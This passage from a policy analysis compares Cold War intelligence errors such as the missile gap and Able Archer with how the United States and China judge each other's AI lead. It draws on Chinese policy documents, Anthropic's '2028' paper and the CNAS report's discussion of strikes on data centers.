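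The military services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. The lower forecasts were more accurate, but that doesn't show the Army and Navy were less self-interested.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but they had covered only part of the country. The flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Anyone who believed in the missile gap could still suppose that the missiles were somewhere else. That August the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the photographs covered most of the likely missile sites, and analysts sharply cut their estimate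 of the Soviet force.

In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. The claim proved false, as the United States had been ahead all along, but the country still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared falling behind the United States. The United States was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared that these could reach Moscow within minutes. In March 1983, Reagan announced a program to develop missile defenses. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that advances in electronics were making conventional weapons far more destructive.

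In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered Soviet intelligence officers to look for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, in an operation called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals had to check, among other things, how many lights were on in government buildings at night and whether blood banks were increasing their stocks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues doubted there would be an attack. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports then alarmed Moscow further.

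The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, described the model in a secret 1990 report, released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data and set American strength at 100. Soviet analysts considered their country reasonably safe at around 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The score depended on thousands of choices about which data to include and how much weight to give them, so it was less precise than it looked.

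The Soviet Union was falling behind in electronics and economic strength, so the model may have been right about which side was gaining. The serious mistake was to treat American superiority as evidence of a plan to attack, and no such plan has come to light.

Historians still disagree about how close this fear came to causing a war. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practiced procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders may have taken the danger of an American attack seriously, and that the United States may have put relations on a hair trigger without realizing it. CIA analysts had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war. The historian Simon Miles agrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020),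 which draws on Warsaw Pact archives. The alert alone doesn't settle the question, because a cautious military might take the same step without expecting an attack. Records of what the top Soviet leaders thought that week would be better evidence, but most of those records remain closed.

### Which errors exaggerate a lead and which hide one

| Error | Usual effect on the estimate of a rival | Example |
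|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, when officials fill the gaps with their fears | Too high | Soviet missiles before the Corona photographs |
| Worst-case planning | Too high | Groves on the German bomb in 1944 |
| Budget interests | Too high | Air Force missile forecasts in 1960 |
| Disbelief | Too low | Truman on the Soviet bomb |
| Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do | Too low | German scientists on the American bomb |
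| Bad news not passed up | Too low | CIA paper of September 20, 1949 |

Some of these errors can make a rival look either stronger or weaker than it is. Secrecy made the Soviet missile force look larger than it was but hid Soviet progress on the bomb. Mirror-imaging led Compton to overestimate Germany, and it led German scientists to underestimate the United States. A government therefore can't correct its estimates just by raising or lowering them all.

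### What carries over to AI

Secrecy may be a worse problem with AI than it was with missiles. Corona satellites could settle the argument about Soviet missiles because each missile needed a launch site that a camera could see. Satellites can find data centers, but they can't show how capable an unreleased model is. A company can also copy a model onto more chips without changing anything visible from above. If Besk wrongly believes that the leader is hiding a much better system, there may be no equivalent of the Corona photographs to correct that belief.

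Worst-case planning and budget interests don't depend on the technology, so they probably apply to AI too. A cyber command that wants more money has a reason to describe its rival as far ahead, and AI companies also have an interest in talk of a race. Leaders could also miss bad news about their own programs, since the manager of a struggling national chip program has a strong reason to report that it is on schedule.

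Analysts who assume that a rival needs as many chips as they do will underestimate it if it finds a method that needs fewer, an error much like the one over heavy water. Theft could also close a lead almost at once, as it helped to do in 1949. A rival that copied a model would need no design work, only enough chips to run it, so analysts relying on their earlier count of its chips would have no warning.

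Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But if Jervis is right about how people change their minds, officials could explain away a long series of small improvements and then panic after one dramatic demonstration, as Washington did after Sputnik.

Open publication should prevent some of the older mistakes. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, whereas American analysts in 1949 had no way to obtain a Soviet bomb and test it. Papers and public test scores also make it much harder to overlook a whole line of research, at least until laboratories stop publishing.

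More evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. Published estimates of the American lead range from about one to ten months, so officials can find a credible estimate to support almost any belief. Rendall and colleagues add that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers have already compromised its systems, in which case both sides could expect to win.

American analysts needed about three years to correct the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A government that expects a decisive breakthrough in AI within months might act on a similar mistake before discovering it.

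Jervis recommends that officials write down in advance what evidence would count against their theories, and that governments assign people to argue for unpopular views. Besk might record, for example, that if the leader's secret model is 14 months ahead, the next public release should show an unusually large jump. If the jump didn't come, Besk would have a reason to lower its estimate. Its most suspicious analysts could still reply, sometimes correctly, that the leader was holding back its best version.

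## Judging what Beijing believes about the American lead

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how far behind the United States its members think China is. Foreign analysts have to infer it from plans, speeches, military journals, spending, and public statements by scholars and company heads. The three doubts that Patell and Guest list are a useful guide to what to look for. Chinese sources offer some evidence on whether officials think a decisive advantage is possible and whether they expect the United States to get one, but very little on whether they expect it to trample others.

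### How much weight each source deserves

The best evidence of what Beijing believes is the choices it makes that sacrifice something else it wants. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the winner would dominate everyone else, would presumably buy every advanced chip it could get, even if that hurt its own chip makers. Official statements are weaker evidence because they require less sacrifice and because Chinese officials write for several audiences at once, including local governments that want instructions and foreign governments that Beijing wants to reassure. But choices reflect constraints as well as beliefs, so a country may seem unconcerned about AGI only because it can't get enough chips.

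| Evidence, from most to least weight | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chip purchases, control over data centers and models | What the government will give up for AI | A shortage of chips or money can look like a lack of interest |
| Speeches by Xi Jinping and official accounts of Politburo meetings | What the top leaders want officials to do | Short and formulaic |
| National plans | Priorities, sometimes with targets | So long that a single phrase may mean little |
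| Articles by senior officers | Which ideas are respectable in the armed forces | The leadership may not share them |
| Local plans and state-funded laboratories | How officials interpret the national line | Local governments compete for money and prestige |
| Company heads and scholars | How well-informed people see the technology | They may have no influence on policy |

These sources are not independent of one another, so fifty documents that repeat the same official slogan are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short essays by specialists, Johanna Costigan observes that officials use slogans such as "AI+" to cue companies on what to focus on.

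### A term with two meanings

Much of the disagreement among analysts is over how to translate 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "general-purpose". A translator can therefore write "artificial general intelligence", which implies human-level ability, or, equally correctly, "general-purpose AI", which could describe any model that handles many kinds of work, including models already on sale.

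In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents that use the term. They concluded that it refers to a broad search for more capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, match it or exceed it. They preferred to translate it as "general AI" and drop the comparison with humans.

The term appeared in the official account of a Politburo meeting that Xi led in 2023. In *Does China care about AGI?*, the China specialist Kyle Chan (2026) takes it to mean general-purpose AI. He cites a follow-up article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which contrasted general AI with specialized AI that can do only one kind of task. But the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes a system that draws inferences as a person does and solves new problems creatively. That description is close to many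 definitions of AGI, so the passage supports his reading less than he suggests.

Context sometimes settles which meaning is intended. In a 2025 speech, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, defined the term as human-level cognitive ability and said that AI would go on to surpass it. Other uses remain ambiguous. In 2023 the Beijing city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan finds that they hardly differ from other AI policies, since they offer the usual support for computing power, data, models and applications. But they also mention exploring new paths through robotics and brain-inspired systems, which ordinary industrial policy would not need.

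### The written record since AlphaGo

Chinese military writers paid little attention to AI until 2015. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* reviews 140 Chinese articles on the subject from 1988 to 2022, most of them by people at military institutes, universities and companies. Interest rose after the Pentagon announced a strategy of using new technology to keep its military edge, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol. The most cited article in the sample analyzed how AlphaGo worked and what armies could do with the same methods.

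One of its authors was Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In another article that year, he argued that an army can catch up in mechanization by buying better equipment, and in information technology by working at it for long enough. He thought an army that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because war might not leave it enough time. His argument does not depend on superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

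Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and together they name it more often than all other countries combined. Most authors wanted to narrow the gap with the Americans and did not write about overtaking them. But the sample includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who publish on military AI tend to believe in it. Two of the few skeptics, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could damage the PLA's modernization.

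In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. The plan mentions 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) once, in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. Hannas and colleagues pay more attention to the plan's goal of a "first mover advantage". They take it to imply an ever-widening gap between the leader and everyone else, because AI may help to build better AI, but the phrase may refer only to the ordinary commercial benefits of being early. The plan was partly a response to Washington. Many Chinese strategists had read two 2016 White House reports on AI as a sign that the Americans were about to make AI a national strategy.

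In January 2025 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the armed forces, printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article by Hu and his colleague Rong Ming (Rong and Hu, 2025). They spell out the Chinese term once and then use the English letters AGI, so there is little doubt that they mean human-level AI. They reject the common view that AI only improves existing weapons, and argue that AGI would speed up science and favor attackers so strongly that the best defense would be to strike first. A much weaker side, they say, might have no chance to act at all. They end by urging readers to guard against a surprise strike by an adversary with AGI.

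Rong and Hu also warn against overreacting. They argue that armies will find AGI hard to assess because nobody has experience of it in war, and could easily overestimate an adversary. Better predictions might not help, since commanders who trust them could become overconfident and gamble. Rong and Hu also doubt that humans could control a system more intelligent than themselves.

Rong and Hu's passage on striking first is about how AGI's offensive power would change war. They never discuss attacks on laboratories or data centers, so their article doesn't suggest that China would bomb a laboratory to stop it from building AGI.

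The article carries some weight because of who wrote it and where it appeared. Hu was a major general who designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and Xi personally signed an order honoring him. PLA Daily's editors check articles against military and Party positions. But the article was one of a long series on future warfare, and its English translator found no follow-up. PLA writers spent the next year on more practical matters, such as how to buy and use DeepSeek's models. The article shows that a respected military thinker had considered the danger of an adversary with AGI, but not that his superiors agreed with him.

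In August 2025 the Chinese government issued its AI+ plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Chan, the plan does not refer to AGI directly. Johnson still sees AGI in it, because it relies on foundation models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

In DigiChina's collection, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026, up from six in the 2021 plan. One clause calls for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The same six characters appear in China's 2017 AI plan, so this description is correct only if their meaning had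 changed since then. It may have, because by 2026 the heads of China's best-known laboratories were using the term for human-level AI, and the drafters must have known how people would read it.

Even on that reading, the commitment is weak. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. "Explore" is also mild compared with the "decisive breakthroughs" and "extraordinary measures" that the drafters demanded on semiconductors and other core technologies.

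### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Most specialists think it is not. In April, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, medicine and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a similar argument in a 2025 essay for The Wire China. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They found no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI.

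Chan's strongest evidence is Beijing's behavior. If Beijing were racing, he argues, it would have rushed to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, taken over the data centers of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and told laboratories to stop giving their best models away. In February 2026 it was instead limiting chip imports to protect domestic chip makers, leaving the data centers in private hands and promoting open models.

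One of these signs became less clear within months. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. But at a conference in Shanghai that month, laboratory leaders said the government had put no pressure on them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Even if Beijing imposes limits, it may do so because it is worried about hackers, and have no interest in a race to AGI.

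The chip program is harder to interpret. China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, shows that Beijing can organize a crash program when it considers something vital, and it has not organized one for AGI. But advanced chips are what Chinese developers most lack, so a government that planned to reach AGI in ten years might also start with chips. Private spending is also ambiguous. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chinese companies have much less capital, so they could want AGI just as much and still spend far less.

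Johnson argues that the Party wants both AI adoption and AGI, because adoption brings growth and public support while breakthroughs reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with backing from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In April 2025 Shanghai launched a program on several branches of general AI, and Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in the field.

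Some of this is hard to dispute. Chan agrees that the Beijing institute exists to pursue AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide effort to develop AI for robots, drones and vehicles, which many Chinese researchers see as a route to AGI. Analysts who look only for very large language models could therefore miss part of what China is doing.

But much of Johnson's case depends on translating 通用人工智能 as AGI wherever it appears. The translator of Rong and Hu objects that much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. The provincial competitions Johnson cites, in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, were for AI applications, which fits the adoption reading. He also argues that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, even though Xi never used the term. If silence about AGI can count as evidence of interest in it, his claim is hard to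 disprove.

The evidence on Beijing's priorities up to the middle of 2026 fits Chan's account better, but Johnson is right that the government pays for AGI research and wants China to have the best models. Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a similar point in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. She argues that valuing applications doesn't mean giving up on the frontier.

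Beijing's priorities may explain why the American lead has not caused a crisis. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) recalls a panel discussion at which Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi and heard what American laboratories were saying, he would find their lead nearly intolerable. Krejsa asked why the lead had not been more destabilizing. A leader who expects AI to spread as electricity did can tolerate a six-month lag, but the same lag would look far more dangerous to Xi if he came to share the American laboratories' expectations.

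### How Chinese developers see the gap

The heads of Chinese laboratories talk about AGI much more freely than officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's destination. Laboratory heads are also frank about their shortage of computing power. At a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. The 80,000 Hours estimate of 16 to 1 for the two countries as a whole falls within that range.

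Yet many of them expect to catch up. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told the same conference that Chinese teams quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. In June, Z.ai's cofounder Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. That is at least two months earlier than scaling01's forecast of March 2027.

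These people have a commercial interest in what they say. A company that wants investors will play down its lag, and one that wants chips or public money may exaggerate its shortage. Their statements are more credible when they go against those interests. Cai points out, for example, that Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 concedes that the model trails the strongest closed American models.

If Yao is right, the first country to reach AGI would have only a temporary advantage. Chan thinks this view is common in China and helps explain Beijing's calm. But it assumes that Chinese developers can see what the Americans have done and will have time to copy it. Hu warned in 2016 that a war might come first.

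### The reaction to Mythos

Mythos gave Chinese security officials reason to worry because it was good at hacking and they could not test it. Senior Chinese officials have spoken about AI risk since Anthropic announced it, but the best-known statements do not mention Mythos. In June 2026, a week after Anthropic released Fable 5, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's main economic planning agency, promised to strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on AI oversight. In July, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

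On their face, these statements treat powerful AI as a shared danger that governments should manage, and they do not suggest that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage. But they are weak evidence of what the leadership thinks, because a government that felt vulnerable would have little reason to say so at an international conference. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, which quotes both men, one of the writers warns that Xi's speech may have been a performance for foreigners. He compares it to Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, which defended open trade shortly before China began to use trade as a weapon against its neighbors.

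ChinaTalk also asked four of its writers how likely Beijing would be to keep a model's real abilities to itself if a Chinese company built one as powerful as Mythos. Their estimates were 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent, though all four follow Chinese AI closely and had the same evidence. Irene Zhang, who gave the highest estimate, stressed China's history of secret weapons programs. Her colleagues put more weight on the record of private companies and on how freely Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

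A decision to withhold such a model from open release would reveal more than a speech would, because it would mean that Beijing valued the military use of advanced AI above the income and influence that open models bring. American analysts would also have fewer Chinese models to test.

### What export controls suggest about American intentions

Chinese policymakers have felt the American limits on chips most directly. Chan told Congress that two rounds of restrictions shocked the Party and government. The first Trump administration cut the telecommunications company Huawei off from its Taiwanese chip manufacturer and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration then restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Beijing responded by trying to build nearly the whole chip supply chain at home.

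Cai, a Chinese scholar, thinks the first Trump administration wanted to keep technology from particular Chinese companies. In her account, the Biden administration went further and tried to limit how capable Chinese AI could become by controlling chips, manufacturing equipment, design software and memory. Officials called this approach "small yard, high fence", but she observes that the range of restricted technologies kept growing. She thinks the second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to depend on American AI. She says all three administrations believed that China is America's most important competitor in AI.

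Her reading has some support outside China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Biden administration reportedly imposed its controls partly to stay ahead of China in AGI. If Chinese officials believe this, they can infer from the controls that Washington expects AGI to matter a great deal, whatever they think of the technology themselves.

Jervis expected officials to overestimate how well a rival coordinates its actions. Cai mostly avoids this mistake. She explains that the Pentagon worries about worst cases while the Commerce Department also considers lost sales, and that Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China while Anthropic supports strict controls. But she concludes that these groups disagree only about how to compete with China and how much to give up to do so.

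She describes economic and technological harm, and expects Chinese industry to find substitutes over time, though at a cost. She doesn't claim that the United States plans to use advanced AI to attack China or threaten its survival. The military writers are more pessimistic. Wang Li, who works for a state-owned defense electronics company, wrote in 2017 that being backward means "being under the control of others". That is closer to a fear of being trampled, but it is a general lesson about weakness, not a claim about American plans.

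### What the leadership may know in private

Cai and Hu are well placed to know how Chinese experts think, but neither can show what Xi believes. The public record doesn't show how many months the leadership thinks China is behind, whether anyone has briefed it on decisive strategic advantage, or how it expects the United States to use a large lead. The intelligence services' assessments and the PLA's classified ones aren't public either. Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that his research gave him no view into China's defense sector.

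China has hidden large strategic programs before. It kept its early work on nuclear weapons and a satellite highly secret, and under Mao it built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from the United States and the Soviet Union. Zhang argues that a model would be easier to hide than a factory, since satellite pictures of a data center reveal little. The people would be harder to hide, because China has few top AI researchers, they know one another, and colleagues would notice if several disappeared into government work.

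Spying could matter even more than a secret program. If Chinese intelligence has obtained unpublished test results from Anthropic or OpenAI, Xi may have a better estimate of the American lead than any outside analyst. If it hasn't, he may be relying on the same public benchmarks as everyone else and on the claims of company heads, who have their own reasons to make the gap look large or small.

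## Judging what Washington and other capitals believe

Americans argue about Chinese AI in newspapers, congressional hearings and company reports, so a foreign analyst has far more to read about Washington's beliefs than an American analyst has about Beijing's. But it is hard to tell which speakers influence policy and which are trying to sell something.

### The fear of being caught

A lagging state fears what a rival with a large lead could do to it, while a leader with a small lead fears that its rival will catch up. Both can be alarmed at once if the follower thinks the lead is large and the leader thinks it is small. Suppose the country that Arland and Besk trail is actually eight months ahead. If its officials believe the lead is only two months, they will rush to extend it. Besk, which thinks the lead is 14 months, may see the rush as a bid for dominance.

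Rushing can also make AI less safe. If thorough testing of a new model takes three months, a developer that is eight months ahead can finish the tests and still release first, but one that thinks its rival is only two months behind has a reason to cut the tests short.

The leader can protect its position without using force by refusing to sell chips to its rival, keeping its methods secret and spending more on research. But these steps widen the lead or hide its size, which makes the lagging state more afraid. If the leader expects its rival to overtake it anyway, it may consider using force while it is still ahead.

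### How Americans came to believe in a race

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race from July 2017, when China published its AI plan. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored magazine article that called the contest at least as important as the space race. Some Americans also overstated China's spending. Arthur Herman of the conservative Hudson Institute wrote that Xi had set aside $150 billion in government money for AI. That figure probably comes from the plan's 2030 target of one trillion yuan for the output of China's core AI industry, not from a budget.

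In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The chip controls are better evidence of those officials' beliefs than the conversations, because the controls cost American companies sales.

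In November 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China made a Manhattan Project-style program for AGI the top recommendation of its annual report. A freelance journalist, writing in the Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The commission could only advise, so its report is weak evidence of what the government intended to do.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The gap between Chinese and American models was unusually small then, though many Americans had assumed the chip controls would keep it wide. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said R1 proved the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that held American companies back. The next day Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which sells data services to AI developers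 and the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America had to win the "AI war".

The Trump administration still described AI as a race, but often meant a competition to spread American technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to a China that learned to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who wants customers for American chips has much less reason to fear a sudden Chinese breakthrough than one who expects the first AGI to decide the race, and a Chinese analyst who reads only the word "race" would miss this difference.

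Washington's signals on AI were mixed in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". But the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing that May and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks.

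### The case for a larger lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on the day Trump and Xi met, makes the fullest recent case for pressing the American advantage. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match the newest ones until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more from AI by adopting it faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

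The argument starts with chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. More chips let developers run more experiments, which lead to better methods, and better models help build their successors. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have stayed close because they smuggle chips, rent banned ones in other countries and copy American models through distillation. If Washington stopped these practices, the American lead should grow.

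Anthropic also argues that a close race would be more dangerous than a lopsided one, because companies would skip safety work and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

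In the paper, Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and give Washington more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. It doesn't consider that such a lead might frighten Beijing into taking more risks. A lead of 12 to 24 months falls within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive, so a Chinese official who had read both would have reason to worry. Anthropic does say that the competition has no finish line and that it hopes for peaceful relations. The company has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors.

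Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his ChinAI newsletter with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has now moved to 2028. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that armies can field a new AI capability within weeks. He found in his research on earlier technologies that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

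Ding's timeline matters for policy because the drawbacks of chip controls grow over time. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, China may have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have achieved little. Ding also doubts that China would be better than the United States at adopting AI. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's military shares technology with industry less efficiently than the American military does.

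Ding's historical evidence is weaker if AI can speed up its own development, since electricity couldn't design better generators. He responds with the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. The example shows that automation creates new work, but it is only one small experiment. Some uses of AI also spread faster than others. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's slower timeline is more convincing for a drone force, which would need new equipment and training.

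Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors increases the danger under some conditions and reduces it under others. But that finding concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage. His stronger point is that tighter chip controls would hinder the cooperation with China on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

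### Who gains from talk of a race

Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the story of an AI race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a proposed California law on safety testing would let China take the lead.

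These examples show that companies used the story, but they are weaker evidence that the companies caused officials to believe it. China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and some officials would have worried without any lobbying. The companies also wanted different policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to tighten chip controls, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to loosen them. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, and it discloses that its main funder is a foundation that the article lists among the influences on Biden's policy.

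A belief that began as a sales pitch can still affect what a government does. For a rival trying to predict American policy, the belief's origin matters less than whether officials would act on it when doing so required sacrifices.

### The report that discussed bombing data centers

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It does not forecast whether AGI will arrive.

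Its summary is fairly calm. It says that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. It also says that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Its nine recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, a practice exercise on whether and when Washington should block a Chinese AGI effort, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary doesn't mention military strikes, but according to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, the full report called on the government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force could feasibly keep China from reaching AGI first.

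The passages that caused the uproar, in the body of the report, discuss what a "laggard state" could do if its rival reached AGI first, including sabotage by cyberattack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he called missiles and bombs the "final option" and the most dangerous one, and noted that conventional weapons could destroy data centers. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, adds his warning that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China had never crossed. The report also considers preventive strikes, before China had AGI. It says that American agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit and weigh the risk of a general war.

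Stokes made some of his most widely reported remarks at an online event a week later, on September 3. He said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He also wanted policymakers to learn the technology first and "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons.

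His position sounded firmer as the story spread. The South China Morning Post wrote that he had urged Washington to consider strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* for the technology site Futurism, wrote that the lagging United States "could" try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* introduced the same quotation with "should". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented the discussion as a proposal. So did the Chinese website China.com in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a headline that calls the idea "reckless in the extreme".

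The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It presented the report as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology were moving from rules to force. It stressed that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell had later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that the report's ideas could reach the government the same way. It also took Stokes's remark about working backwards from the science as an admission that he had set out to influence policy, though in context he was explaining how policymakers should learn about a new technology.

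American critics objected too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of how China might use them. Wilkins challenged the premise, noting that scientists still disagree about whether AGI is possible. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether the same reasoning would justify Chinese strikes on American data centers.

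TechRadar's second question is especially hard to answer. Stokes's discussion of a laggard state applies to whichever country is behind, which in 2026 is China. If fear of a rival's AGI justifies an American strike, Beijing could claim the same justification before Washington could.

### What each side could infer

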